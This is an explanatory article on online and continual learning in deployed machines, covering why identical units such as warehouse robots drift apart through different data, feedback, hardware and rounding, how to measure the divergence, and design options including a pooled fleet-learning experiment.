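# Online learning in deployed machines: how identical units drift apart, and how to test, monitor and audit them

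## Machines that keep learning after release

Online learning in a deployed machine means that the machine keeps adjusting itself from experience after its maker has shipped it. Most machine-learning products do not do this. A model is a large set of numbers, called weights, that determine its output for each input. In training, the developer starts with random weights and adjusts them over many examples until the outputs are good enough for the job. Training normally ends before release, and the developer fixes the weights, tests that version and ships identical copies of it. *Teaching AI to learn*, a January 2026 explainer from Transformer, describes the same sequence for the large language models behind chatbots, whose weights stay frozen after release even when a user praises an answer.

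A machine that keeps learning after release has no fixed version. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* describes an imaginary coding assistant whose weights change as users accept, reject or correct its suggestions. Its weights in month six differ from those in month one and from those the developer evaluated. If each customer has a separate copy, the copies can also diverge. Test results from one copy then may not hold for the others, and a fault in one may never appear in another.

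A *unit* is one deployed copy of such a product, for example one robot, one hospital's installation or one user's assistant. The *release* is the version that the developer tested and shipped, and a *fleet* is all the units in service that started from the same release. A unit's *learned state* is everything in it that experience has changed, which can include weights, stored memories or thresholds. The *update rule* is the procedure that turns a unit's experience into a new learned state.

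### Online, continual and on-device learning

Several overlapping terms describe learning after release. In online learning, the system updates as data arrive, one example or small batch at a time, without waiting for a complete dataset. *Multi-Level Feature Fusion for Continual Learning in Visual Quality Inspection* (2026) defines continual learning as the ability to acquire and integrate new knowledge step by step throughout the lifecycle. The main difficulty is catastrophic forgetting, in which learning a new task makes the model worse at the old ones. In on-device learning, the training computation runs on the unit's own hardware. A robot that retrains itself every night on its own processor does all three.

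What the unit should do with its old knowledge depends on how its surroundings change. Pavan, Pezzarossa and colleagues (2026), in *What changes after deployment?*, surveyed about 70 works on learning in microcontrollers, the very small computers inside sensors and wearables, and sorted them by the kind of change:

- Conditions change once, at installation, and then hold steady. A voice device learns the wake word its owner has chosen and needs no further adaptation.
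- Conditions keep shifting, and old knowledge loses its value. A pressure sensor tracks the drift in its own measurements and discards outdated corrections.
- New tasks arrive while the old ones still matter. A brain-machine interface learns new motor commands and has to retain the earlier ones.

The last two cases have the same mathematical definition and differ only in whether earlier learning is worth keeping. That judgement depends on the application and cannot be made from the data alone. A warehouse robot should probably forget how its worn gripper behaved once a technician has replaced the part, but it should remember how to handle a product that comes back every December.

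Ordinary software updates differ from continual learning because the developer decides on each change, tests the new version and distributes it as a new release. Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (2026), exclude from their definition of continual learning both new versions and fine-tuning that a user starts (a one-off round of extra training on the user's own data), because in neither case does the system adapt continuously by itself. The difference matters for safety because a software update has a natural point for testing before it takes effect, whereas an update rule that runs by itself every night has none unless the designer builds one in.

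### Three levels, and a notation for the state

Pacchiardi and colleagues classify learning after release by where the change is stored. Their scheme suits language models, which process a limited span of input, called the context window, in each session.

| Level | What changes | How long it lasts | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-context | The contents of the context window | Until the session ends | A chatbot that follows a correction from earlier in the same conversation |
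| Storage-based | An external store that the system writes to and reads from | Across sessions | A chatbot's memory of its user; an agent's files of notes |
| Parameter-based | The weights, or other parameters of the system | Across sessions | A robot that retrains part of its model overnight |

One system can combine all three, though not everyone would call them all learning. The Oxford Martin article reserves the term for changes to the weights and treats a chatbot's recall of a name as a lookup. The broader usage is more helpful to someone who runs a fleet, because a stored note can change a unit's later behavior just as a changed weight can. However, a person can read and delete the note, which is seldom possible with a weight.

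A frozen system's output depends only on the input x, while a learning system's output also depends on an internal state z, which may hold past inputs and outputs, memories, weights and other settings. The learning system draws its output from a probability distribution p( · | z, x), so the same input can produce a different output once z has changed. After each exchange, the update rule computes a new z from the input, the output and any feedback from the environment. Pacchiardi and colleagues index z by session and turn.

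A fleet needs one more index, for the unit. Write zᵢ(n) for the state of unit i after n updates, eᵢ(n) for the experience that goes into the next update, and U for the update rule. Then

zᵢ(n+1) = U( zᵢ(n), eᵢ(n) ), with zᵢ(0) = z₀ for every unit.

All units share z₀, the release, and may share U, but they do not share eᵢ. Tests before shipping give information about p( · | z₀, x), while customers deal with p( · | zᵢ(n), x).

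The state itself is a poor basis for comparison because it has far too many dimensions, most of which don't correspond to behaviour a tester would recognise. Pacchiardi and colleagues therefore describe a system by a much smaller behavioural profile of its capabilities (what it can do) and propensities (what it tends to do). The same reasoning applies to a fleet, where two units may hold different weights and still act alike. So *drift* means the change in one unit's behaviour over time, measured against the release, and *per-unit divergence* means the difference in behaviour between units of the same release at the same time.

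### Central updates and local adaptation

A maker can organise persistent learning in two ways. With a *central update*, the maker learns a change in one place and sends it to every unit. *When AI Models Can Continually Learn* (Wilf-Townsend, 2025) gives the example of Cursor, a company that updates Tab, a model in its coding assistant, several times a day. Tab remains one model despite these frequent changes. With *local adaptation*, the change stays on a single unit or site. Wilf-Townsend points out that if models develop according to how individuals use them, there will be at least as many models as users. Units can also differ under central updates, for instance when some of them miss an update, but only local adaptation makes them differ by design.

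Makers accept that difference because the machines' surroundings and hardware also differ. Wiley Industry News' *Efficient Deep Learning Model Adaptation* (2026) lists lighting and a change of supplier among the things that can disrupt automated quality control in a factory. NYU Center for Data Science's *Ying Wang introduces world model that keeps learning after training* (2026) mentions similar problems for robots, including objects that weigh less than expected and familiar tasks in an unfamiliar space. Parts also wear unevenly, so the right correction for one machine's sensor may be wrong for another's.

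Machines also keep learning after release because users want different things, and this need is the hardest to meet with central training. In Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning*, a podcast interview, Jessy Lin of the start-up Engram says that two companies may want the same task done differently. Pooling their experience would produce a model that suits neither. Much of what customers want a model to learn is also private. Learning on the device can keep that data there, and it works without a network connection.

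Pavan and colleagues argue that learning on the device has no advantage if conditions stay the same after deployment, because the developer could get the same gain more reliably by collecting more labelled data and retraining offline. If conditions do change, the device must fit the learning into a small memory, and it seldom receives correct answers to learn from. The developer also cannot validate the adapted solution before it operates in the field.

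### What is in use in late 2026

The most familiar form is the assistant with a memory, which learns at the storage level. OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* distinguishes details that a user has asked ChatGPT to keep, such as dietary preferences, from information it draws out of past chats. Since April 2025 OpenAI has also used a method it calls dreaming, which curates memories from the chat history in the background. Anthropic's service for running agents, models that carry out multi-step tasks, keeps memories as files. According to Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents*, a customer can give all its agents a read-only store and each user a separate writable one, trace any memory to the session it came from, and restore an earlier version. In May, Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) announced a research preview of a scheduled process that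 reviews past sessions and reorganises the memories. Two users of the same assistant can therefore already have units with the same weights but different learned states.

Industrial inspection comes closer to changing the model itself. MVTec (2025), a German maker of machine-vision software, added a feature named Continual Learning to its HALCON product in November 2025. Vision Systems Design's *MVTec Updates HALCON Software* reports that the feature needs only five to ten images to retrain a model and runs on an ordinary processor, so it fits into smart cameras and sensors. According to MVTec's *Image classification* page, users can refine existing classes or add new ones at any time. Because a person starts the retraining, this is not continual learning by the definition of Pacchiardi and colleagues. That distinction may matter little to an auditor, because two factories that bought the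 same software can still end up with different classifiers, and someone has to know which one passed which test.

The literature on small sensors is growing fast, and most of the works that Pavan and colleagues surveyed appeared after 2023. They also found a persistent gap between researchers' benchmarks and real deployment conditions, so the number of papers is weak evidence of how many learning sensors are in service. Public work on robots is further behind. The NYU work is research on a world model, which predicts what will happen next and can respond to mismatches while the robot is planning. Published accounts of a commercial fleet in which every robot retrains its own weights on the job are hard to find.

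Start-ups have gone furthest towards giving each customer separate weights. Engram trains a model for each team inside a workplace product, mostly using *adapters*, small sets of trainable weights added to a larger, fixed model. Its founders name Notion, Microsoft and Harvey as partners. They say that a model trained on a team's documents can need a hundredth of the text processing when used, though this is their own figure. General Catalyst's *Our Investment in Engram* (2026) announced the company's first funding in June, so it cannot have much of a service record yet. Hornstein's *A Startup Emerges From Stealth With Highly Personalized AI* profiles First Person Labs, another young company with similar aims.

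No leading laboratory appears to update a model's weights separately for each user. Wilf-Townsend wrote in December 2025 that no laboratory had released a general-purpose model able to update itself through everyday use. Ten months later, Google Research's *The sleep framework* still described deployed language models as "largely static". In late November 2026, *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Downes, 2026) discussed a paper by Jiajun Fan and colleagues in which a model that adjusts its own weights was given a damaged version of itself to repair. Downes thought the work might come to count as a turning point, which suggests that products were not already doing this. Google does let business customers train adapters for its Gemini models, but the customer orders the training. This evidence rests on the absence of reports, and a laboratory could be running an unannounced trial.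 Still, Engram's founders, who have reason to watch their larger rivals, say the big laboratories treat continual learning as more of a product effort than a top research priority.

### Two thousand robots

A hypothetical company operates 2,000 warehouse robots, identical when they leave the factory, that pick goods from shelves and pack them into boxes. Each robot runs a large fixed model with an adapter of one million parameters. Once a night, while the robot charges, the update rule adjusts the adapter using the day's successful and failed picks. This is both parameter-based learning and local adaptation. One robot works in a cold store among damp cardboard, while another handles glossy cosmetics boxes under bright lamps. After a year, the fleet has passed through 365 × 2,000 = 730,000 learned states, none of which was tested before release.

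The company can track how its robots differ by giving many of them the same fixed collection of test inputs, a *probe set*, and measuring the *disagreement rate*, the share of those inputs on which two robots give different answers. It can also store a copy of each robot's learned state at a known time, a *snapshot*, and keep an *update log* of what changed the state, when, and from which data. These records allow a *rollback*, which returns a robot to an earlier snapshot or to the release.

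The company would need much less of this if its robots were frozen, because the two assumptions behind ordinary testing would then hold. Pacchiardi and colleagues call them temporal invariance and user invariance. Temporal invariance means that behaviour stays the same over time, which is certain if zᵢ(n) = z₀ for every n. User invariance means that behaviour is the same for every user, which is certain if zᵢ(n) = zⱼ(n) for every pair of units. Nightly local adaptation gives up both assumptions, but either can fail without the other. If the company pooled each day's experience and sent all 2,000 robots the same new adapter, last month's test would be out of date, but a test of any one robot tonight would cover the fleet. If each robot calibrated itself once at installation and then stopped, an old test of that robot would still be valid but would be little evidence about the others.

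Researchers disagree about how much testing could replace them. Pacchiardi and colleagues argue that it is infeasible to fully evaluate general-purpose systems after every update when they adapt often and separately for each user, and propose studying the paths such systems may take. They accept that more traditional learning systems, with a few well-defined tasks, can be tested comprehensively after each step. A picking robot falls between the two, because its job is narrow enough to check automatically every night, but its underlying large model can respond to far more situations than any such check would cover.

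## Why identical copies come to behave differently

Two units of the same release start from the same state z₀ and run the same update rule, so they would stay identical if they also received exactly the same experience and did exactly the same arithmetic. Differences can therefore enter only through the experience or through the hardware that senses the world and computes the update. The update rule may then shrink a difference, let it add up or multiply it. Over a year of nightly updates, this effect can matter more than what caused the difference.

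### Different data, and the same data in a different order

The most obvious cause is that units do different work. A robot in a cold store and one that handles cosmetics train on different goods, so their adapters change in different ways. Customers want this difference. But two robots in the same aisle also diverge, because one happens to pick up a crushed carton and the other doesn't, and this divergence benefits nobody.

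Identical copies can also drift apart when they receive the same training examples in a different order, because each example changes the weights and the effect of the next example depends on those weights. *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) measured this by continuing to train two copies of a partly trained language model with 76.8 million weights. When the copies received their batches of text in a different order, the distance between their updates after 200 steps was about 1.43 times the size of an update. Unrelated updates of equal size would be √2 ≈ 1.41 times that size apart, so the copies' updates were practically unrelated. Their losses (average prediction errors) on unseen text differed by about 0.5. Copies that received the same batches in the same order, and differed only by a tiny change at the start, ended with losses less than 0.06 apart.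 A different order adds a new difference at every step rather than only at the start.

### Feedback from a unit's own actions

A deployed unit also influences its own training data. People may react to what it does, or it may choose its next input, for instance by deciding which shelf to approach. Pacchiardi and colleagues regard both situations as more complex than a fixed stream of data, because the unit's outputs affect its later inputs.

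Chance alone can split a fleet into groups that behave differently. Suppose every warehouse robot tries a new product twice with a grip from above, and switches permanently to a side grip if both attempts fail. If the grip from above works 80% of the time, both attempts fail with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. In a fleet of 2,000, about 80 robots will switch, even if they all handle the same product under the same lamps. Those 80 collect no further evidence about the better grip, so more experience won't correct them.

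The same thing happens in reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and reward. Hussing, d'Aliberti and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained one algorithm several times on simulated control tasks. In a task where a simulated cheetah has to run, one trained cheetah started with a small hop, another walked at first, and a third made a medium hop before a larger jump. Only the random choices during training differed.

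### Forgetting

Ordinary training reduces the error only on the examples it is given. If a new product and one last packed in December depend on the same weights, the update changes those weights to suit the new product. Units with different work schedules therefore lose different skills. A robot that has packed only cosmetics since spring may have become worse at packing heavy sacks, while a neighbouring robot that still packs a few sacks a week has not.

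Forgetting can also make units behave more alike again. If two robots move to the same site and both discard what they learned before, their old differences fade.

### Bodies, sensors and processors

Robots of the same model differ physically. *ALOHA Unleashed* (2024) lists base positions for 12 robots from one research fleet, and the same distance varied by up to 11 millimetres from robot to robot. According to *Physical AI* (2026), robots that share a model name can also differ in camera placement, fingertip wear, firmware and controller gains (settings for how strongly the motors correct an error).

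Such differences can make a learned skill fail even when no weights change. *SPACE* (2026) trained a control policy on 50 demonstrations of a robot arm lifting a box from the floor onto a desk. The policy succeeded in 98% of attempts on the arm used for the demonstrations, but in only 18% on a second arm of the same model. The suspected causes were wear, manufacturing variation and setup details such as cable tension. The comparison used only one pair of arms, so 18% may not be typical, but it shows that units in a fleet can perform differently on their first day, before any local learning. Local learning might then make the arms' performance more alike by giving them different weights that compensate for their physical differences.

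Differences between cameras can also make identical image classifiers disagree. Cidon, Pergament and colleagues (2020), in *Characterizing and Taming Model Instability Across Edge Devices*, mounted five phones in a dark room, showed them the same pictures on a screen and ran one fixed model on the resulting photographs. Accuracy was similar on every phone, between 59% and 64%, but for 14–17% of the pictures the model classified at least one phone's photograph correctly and at least one other's incorrectly. The researchers then varied one stage at a time. Converting the same raw photographs with two different image-processing programs produced such conflicts for 14% of the pictures, and saving them in different compression formats did so for just under 10%. In a further test, all the phones received identical image files. The conflict rate fell to 0.64%, and the remaining conflicts came from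 differences in how the phones decoded JPEG files. The researchers detected no conflicts caused by the phones' processors.

Newer work on language models attributes a larger role to processors and their software. In *Decision models for UAVBench and the viability of edge deployment*, Michelson, Muric and colleagues (2026) tested the same model files on a Mac and on a small Qualcomm board of the kind a drone could carry, using 2,000 multiple-choice questions about drone missions. Of two models, the same one did better on both machines. However, individual answers differed between the machines, and the differences were reproducible. Because the software builds differed as well as the chips, these differences cannot be attributed to the hardware alone.

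*Same Text, Different Prediction* (2026) reports a cleaner comparison, in which a frozen text classifier was moved from one graphics processor to one ordinary processor with the same software version. Its scores changed slightly, but no labels changed in 128 comparisons for each of two model families. That result is still compatible with labels changing about 2% of the time. The way a phone compresses the arithmetic made more difference. When the classifier used 8-bit numbers whose scaling adjusts during use, a text's scores changed with the other texts in its batch. A version with fixed scaling gave identical results on both phone processors.

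### Rounding in parallel arithmetic

Computers round nearly every intermediate result. Single precision, a common number format, keeps about seven significant digits, so 10⁸ + 1 rounds to 10⁸. The order of addition can therefore change a sum. For example, (1 + 10⁸) − 10⁸ gives 0, but 1 + (10⁸ − 10⁸) gives 1. Most real differences are much smaller and affect only the last digit, a relative change of roughly 10⁻⁷.

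A chip that works in parallel splits a long sum into parts and adds up the partial sums. The order in which it adds them may depend on the type of chip, the batch size or which part finishes first. Two units can therefore compute slightly different updates from the same data. Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, found a difference of 0.003% in the output of one such operation. They could switch the variation off, but this reduced speed by about 15%.

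### A model with one parameter

A single number is enough to show what an update rule does with these differences. Let x(t) be one setting of a unit after t nightly updates, measured as its distance from the release, so that x(0) = 0. Each night

x(t+1) = a·x(t) + noise,

where the noise has mean zero and variance s² and is independent between nights and between units. The factor a determines how much of the old deviation survives the night.

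Now take two units and let V(t) be the variance of the difference between them. Multiplying a quantity by a multiplies its variance by a², and the variances of two independent noises add up to 2s². So

V(t+1) = a²·V(t) + 2s², with V(0) = 0,

which gives V(t) = 2s²·(1 + a² + a⁴ + … + a^(2(t−1))).

With a = 1, every term in the bracket equals 1, and V(t) = 2s²t. After 365 nights the variance is 730s². The typical gap, its square root, is about 27 times the size of one night's noise and still growing. With a = 0.9, the pull towards the release removes a tenth of each unit's deviation every night, and the variance approaches a limit of 2s²/(1 − 0.81) ≈ 10.5s². It gets within 2% of this limit in 20 nights and stays there. The pull bounds divergence because it removes more from a unit that has drifted further.

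| a | Variance of the difference after 365 nights | Typical gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10.5s² | 3.2s |
| 0.99 | 100s² | 10s |
| 1 | 730s² | 27s |
| 1.01 | about 142,000s² | 377s |

The last two rows show that a small change in a makes a large difference. Feedback can push a above 1, because a unit that slightly favours one way of working gets more experience of it.

The pull has a price, which appears when the sites really do need different settings. Suppose that the best setting at a site is μ, that each night's data move the unit a fraction p of the way towards μ, and that the designer's pull moves it a fraction r of the way back to the release. Then

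x(t+1) = (1 − p − r)·x(t) + p·μ + noise,

and the unit settles around μ·p/(p + r). With p = 0.05 and r = 0 it adapts completely, and the variance of the chance difference between two units at the same site levels off near 20.5s². With p = r = 0.05 that variance falls to 10.5s², but the unit makes only half of the adaptation it needs.

Training data keep the units' settings similar wherever the data carry information about the right setting. If a setting has no effect on success, p is zero, and unless the designer adds a pull, the setting wanders as it does when a = 1. The units in a fleet can therefore stay consistent in what their training rewards while drifting apart in everything else.

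The pull also causes forgetting. With a = 0.9, a lesson from 30 nights ago keeps only 0.9³⁰ ≈ 4% of its original effect, so nothing useful would remain by November of what a unit learned about a product the previous December. The pull also makes the order of experience matter. If two units have the same two nights' experience, e₁ and e₂, in opposite orders, one ends at 0.9e₁ + e₂ and the other at 0.9e₂ + e₁. With a = 1, both would end at e₁ + e₂. In real networks, order matters even without this decay, because their updates are not simple sums.

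### How a rounding difference can grow

When a is greater than 1, the initial size of a difference hardly matters. A rounding difference of 10⁻⁷ that grows by 10% per update reaches size 1 after n = ln(10⁷)/ln(1.1) ≈ 169 updates. For a robot with one update a night, this takes about five and a half months. If each night's training consists of several hundred small steps and the growth applies to each step, it takes less than one night. More precise arithmetic helps little, because a starting difference a thousand times smaller takes only 72 or 73 more updates to reach the same size. Mathematicians call this growth of tiny differences sensitive dependence on initial conditions.

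In an early demonstration with real networks, Summers and Dinneen trained small image classifiers on a standard set of photographs in ten categories, in groups of 100, varying only one source of randomness within each group. The networks classified about 90% of test images correctly. Pairs of them disagreed on 10.7% of the images when the starting weights varied, 10.6% when the order of the data varied and 10.5% when only the low-level arithmetic varied. Changing a single starting weight by the smallest amount the number format allows led to about as much disagreement, 10.6%. The same change in a linear model, which has no hidden layers, altered no test predictions.

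Those networks started from random weights, but a deployed unit starts from a finished model. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) tested how much this matters. They copied a network at various points in its training, altered one copy slightly and trained both on identical batches with all later randomness removed. They calculated the loss along the straight line between the two final sets of weights. A rise in the middle, called a loss barrier, means the networks have settled in separate low-loss regions. At the start of training, altering one weight was enough to produce a barrier. After only 0.5% of training, the same changes had much less effect, and halfway through, only changes about a tenth as large as the initial weights had any effect. Models already trained on another task were orders of magnitude more stable.

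This is good news for fleets that adapt a finished release, with some qualifications. Some language models were less stable when the researchers adapted them to certain tasks after longer training. The experiment also made only one change, while a fleet meets new differences every night. Summers and Dinneen let the randomness continue, and their networks varied nearly as much in accuracy when the first 50 of 500 passes through the data were identical as when they differed from the start. Kwok and colleagues found that neither the distance between the weights nor the barrier grew exponentially over training. The figure of 169 updates illustrates steady growth and is not a forecast for a real robot.

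Small differences between copies seem to grow during particular periods of training. In the experiments of Liu and colleagues, a random change of size 10⁻⁵ to the weights at step 2,000 altered 35.7% of the model's top predictions after 200 more steps, although the loss stayed nearly the same. After 1,000 more steps, the disagreement was about 27%. The same change at step 4,000 led to only 1–1.5% disagreement. Across ten checkpoints of one run, the size of the training step had a correlation of 0.98 with the later separation, which suggests keeping nightly steps small as an easy precaution. But step size also fell as training went on, so this experiment doesn't fully separate the effect of step size from that of training stage. A model with 1.5 billion weights was steadier, with 2.3% disagreement.

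Liu and colleagues also disturbed the optimiser's memory (the running averages of past updates that many training methods keep) without changing the weights. The effect was about as large. Two units with the same weights can therefore take different next steps, so a unit's learned state has to include this memory if training will continue from it.

Rounding differences do not always grow, even under feedback. *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback* (2026) describes language models run in a feedback loop, where some settings led to a repeating cycle and others to chaos. In the smaller model, rounding differences led two runs to different top predictions in 173 of the chaotic settings and 7 of the periodic ones. Near a stable cycle, the loop shrank the rounding difference. When the layout of the arithmetic was held fixed, the runs were identical to the last bit in all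 448 settings.

### When training depends on the unit's own attempts

Rounding and feedback together produced the largest gaps in these experiments. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) trained a language model of 1.5 billion weights on arithmetic puzzles by reinforcement learning, so that it learned from its own attempts. The reward depended on solving the puzzle. The researchers also recorded how often the model admitted failure after a wrong solution, which did not affect the reward.

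One test varied only how the computer divided each batch into smaller pieces, which changes the order of rounding but not the mathematics. Across six such divisions, the final solve rate ranged from 0.327 to 0.463, and the final rate of admitting failure ranged from 0.186 to 0.848. Repeating a run with the same division gave exactly the same result in five out of five cases, so hidden randomness did not cause the differences.

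In another test, they saved the complete training state halfway through and restarted from it ten times, changing only the random choices in later attempts. The final admission rates ranged from 0.11 to 0.88. This was the widest range in eight such tests. The median standard deviation across the eight was 0.10, so a typical gap would be much smaller. Still, the result shows that units can be identical halfway through training and drift apart afterwards.

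The experiments support the idea that unrewarded behaviour drifts most. After the model learned a neutral phrase, "Thanks for the question", without a rule for when to use it, further training left the phrase's frequency anywhere from 0 to 0.90, depending on the run. When a marker in the prompt determined whether the phrase should appear, 19 of 20 runs still followed the rule perfectly at the end. Smaller tests on two other model families did not show the same large spread in admitting failure, so the size of the spread depends on the model. Even so, the results suggest that similar success rates across a fleet are weak evidence that its units behave alike, including in ways that matter for safety.

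### Experiments with a pull towards a common reference

Feng and colleagues also tried a remedy similar to the pull in the one-parameter model. They penalised the learner for departing from its starting policy on failed attempts in a valid format. Across 20 runs, the standard deviation of the admission rate fell from 0.189 to 0.089. Part of this drop came from slower learning, since runs without the penalty had a standard deviation of 0.139 when they solved as many puzzles as the penalised runs. In a model with 7 billion weights, the penalty produced a larger reduction, from 0.28 to 0.09. That model solved slightly more puzzles with the penalty, while the smaller model solved fewer.

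The timing of the penalty may matter. Among runs that had trained with it from the beginning, keeping it on more than halved the later spread. Introducing it only halfway through reduced the spread on average, but too little for a firm conclusion. A fleet operator would do better to use the penalty from the first night than to rely on adding it after units have drifted apart.

Hussing and colleagues explain that such a pull works without communication between units because units that stay near the same reference also stay near one another. They prove a version of this for policies that choose an action with probability proportional to exp(Q/α), where Q is the action's estimated value and α, the temperature, controls how random the choice is. If two learners' estimates differ by at most Δ in some situation and both use a temperature of at least Δ/κ, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between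 their action probabilities is at most 2κ. This divergence is a standard measure of difference that is zero when the probabilities are identical. For example, if the estimates differ by at most 1 and the temperature is 10, κ is 0.1 and the divergence is at most 0.2.

A unit has no access to another unit's estimates, so the practical method trains two estimators inside each unit and uses the gap between them as a substitute for the gap between units. On 18 simulated tasks, with ten runs each, the method reduced the divergence between runs by about two orders of magnitude, and a well-chosen setting did not reduce performance. The tightest setting reduced one algorithm's performance by about 5% and another's by more than 10%. Learning also took longer.

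The reference policy in these experiments chose actions completely at random, which would make it a poor reference for a robot holding a glass jar. In a small test problem, too much randomness led the learner to overvalue actions it had never tried and abandon the ones that worked. The tested release is a more sensible reference for a fleet, and the general form of the method allows any fixed policy to be used.

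### Measuring the gap between two units

The weights are the easiest thing to compare, because subtracting one file from another takes seconds, but the result can be a poor guide to whether two units behave the same way. Swapping two hidden neurons, along with all their connections, changes many weights but not the output. Many adapters consist of two matrices multiplied together, and doubling one while halving the other doesn't change the output either. Models with identical weights can also behave differently, as Michelson and colleagues found when they ran such models on two devices and got different answers.

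Copies whose weights are closer together can behave less alike. Liu and colleagues trained their larger model with a different optimiser and compared the effects of slight alterations made at different checkpoints. For one checkpoint, the average relative distance between the weights of the original and altered copies was 2.24 × 10⁻⁴, and 59.4% of their generated texts were identical. For another, the distance was only 3.6 × 10⁻⁵, but 39.6% of the texts were identical. Kwok and colleagues found that weight distance was closely related to loss barriers in small image networks, but had little or no relation to them in adapted language models.

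Accuracy is closer to what an operator cares about, but it can hide disagreement between units. Two units that are each right on 95% of yes-or-no cases can disagree on anywhere from 0% to 10% of them, because they disagree exactly when one is right and the other is wrong. If both fail on the same cases, the disagreement rate is 0. If their failures never overlap, it is 10%. If their failures are independent, it is 2 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 9.5%. Accuracy is the same in all three cases, but comparing the units' answers would reveal no errors when they fail on the same cases and most errors when their failures are independent.

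Liu and colleagues found that, at one checkpoint, a tiny change altered 28 of their model's 200 answers on a two-choice test of physical common sense. Accuracy stayed at exactly 56.0%, so 14 answers must have become right and 14 wrong. They attribute such cases to near-ties, where the model scores the two options almost equally and a small change can reverse their order. Cidon and colleagues likewise found that most of the conflicting photographs had low confidence scores. A high disagreement rate can therefore mean many trivial flips on doubtful cases, so it helps to record confidence along with each answer.

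When both are measured by disagreement rate, drift also limits per-unit divergence. If two units differ on an input, at least one of them differs from the release. So if each disagrees with the release on at most 5% of a probe set, they disagree with each other on at most 10% of it. An operator with 2,000 robots can get this bound by comparing each robot with the release, without comparing all 1,999,000 pairs.

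The average disagreement over all pairs is also easy to calculate. If a share q of the units answers yes to a question, about 2q(1 − q) of the pairs disagree on it, or about 2% at q = 0.99. Cidon and colleagues counted the inputs on which any of five phones gave a different answer, but this method does not work for a large fleet. If each of the 2,000 robots independently gave an unusual answer to 1% of inputs, at least one robot would differ from the rest on practically every input.

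Before attributing a difference between units to learning, the operator needs to know how often a single unit gives different outputs for the same scene. Cidon and colleagues photographed a water bottle twice, one second apart, without touching the phone, and the model labelled one photo correctly and the other as a bubble. Testing units on the same stored images removes this source of variation, but it also bypasses their cameras, so a robot may pass the comparison and still behave differently from the others in operation.

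Hussing and colleagues average the divergence between trained policies over the situations those policies reach, because a difference in a situation that never occurs has no consequences. Using a fixed set of probe inputs makes results comparable from night to night, but those inputs may become less typical as the machines' work changes.

An exact comparison is too strict for written output and long movements, because one early difference changes what follows. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, when 35.7% of the top predictions had changed, only 0.8% of the generated texts were still identical. Similarly, a robot that shifts its grip by a centimetre sees a different scene at the next step. For such tasks, comparing outcomes, such as whether the item arrived undamaged, together with the probabilities behind each choice is more informative.

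## Choosing what each unit may learn

Designers control how far the units of a fleet can drift apart by choosing what each unit may change. The table lists five designs from least to most divergence. One product can combine several of them, for example by pairing a weekly central update with text notes at each site.

| Design | What the operator gains | What an auditor must examine | How to undo a change |
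|---|---|---|---|
| No learning in the field | One test of the software holds for the life of the release | The release | Ship a corrected release |
| Pooled experience, one central update | Every unit benefits from what any unit has met | Each new version and the data behind it | Send out an earlier version |
| Readable text memories | Units know the facts and preferences of their own site | The notes, and how the model uses them | Edit or delete the note |
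| Local adapter on a fixed model | Skills fit one machine or site | The behaviour of each adapter | Remove the adapter or load an earlier one |
| Full local weight updates | Units have the most room to adapt | Each unit, as if it were a separate product | Restore a complete earlier copy |

An operator should have a reason for not freezing the units. The maker can still collect recordings from frozen robots, retrain offline and ship a new release, but the robots repeat the same mistakes until that release arrives.

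### One policy for the whole fleet

Pooled learning shortens the delay. Units send their experience to a central learner, which improves a single policy (the model that chooses a robot's actions) and sends it back to all of them. Robohub's *Interactive fleet learning* (2023) traces the popularity of the term "fleet learning" to Elon Musk's use of it for Tesla's cars in 2016. In the version it describes, remote operators take over when a robot's policy is unreliable, and the shared policy learns from the operators' actions.

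Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning while Deploying*, ran such a loop on 16 two-armed robots from the manufacturer AGIBOT. It has five steps:

1. **Imitation.** The team trained a model that turns camera images and a written instruction into arm movements, using 336.6 hours of human demonstrations. They kept a fixed copy of the result as a reference policy.
2. **Learning from recordings.** They trained the policy further on 652.5 hours of recordings. These included the demonstrations, earlier attempts by robots, and sessions in which people deliberately explored failures. A second network, the critic, learned to estimate how likely a movement was to lead to success, and the policy learned to prefer movements that the critic rated highly.
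3. **Deployment.** Four robots restocked groceries, and three worked on each of four longer tasks, such as making tea. A person could take over when a robot needed correction. Each attempt ended with a mark for success or failure.
4. **Central update.** The robots uploaded complete attempts, and the learner trained on roughly equal amounts of old and new data. It changed only the part of the policy that generates movements and left the part that processes images and language as it was.
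5. **Redistribution.** After every 50 training steps, the learner sent the new policy to all the robots, which loaded it between attempts.

The critic is hard to train because a task can last five minutes and produces only one mark, at the end. If most ways of holding a teapot fail and one works, a single estimate can hide the one that works. The critic's training therefore uses the whole spread of values found in the recordings and aims for a high point in that spread, or a lower one when the estimate is uncertain. When the team used a single number instead, the final average score was 0.88 rather than 0.95.

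Each online experiment lasted four hours and produced about 60 robot-hours of data. The scores were:

| Task | Imitation only | After learning from recordings | After learning in deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shelf restocking | 0.70 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Correcting misplaced items | 0.88 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Freezer restocking | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| Open-cooler restocking | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Gongfu tea | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.89 |
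| Fruit juice | 0.66 | 0.74 | 0.90 |
| Cocktail | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.93 |
| Packing shoes | 0.70 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| **Average** | **0.76** | **0.88** | **0.95** |

About 12 of the 19 points of improvement came from the recordings, before the fleet had learned anything in deployment, so a maker could get that part by ordinary retraining. Deployment added most on the four long tasks, where the average rose from 0.79 to 0.91. People scored these tasks step by step and gave half a point for a step that needed one retry, so a score of 0.89 for making tea does not mean that 89% of attempts succeeded. Two competing training methods each averaged 0.85 over the eight tasks.

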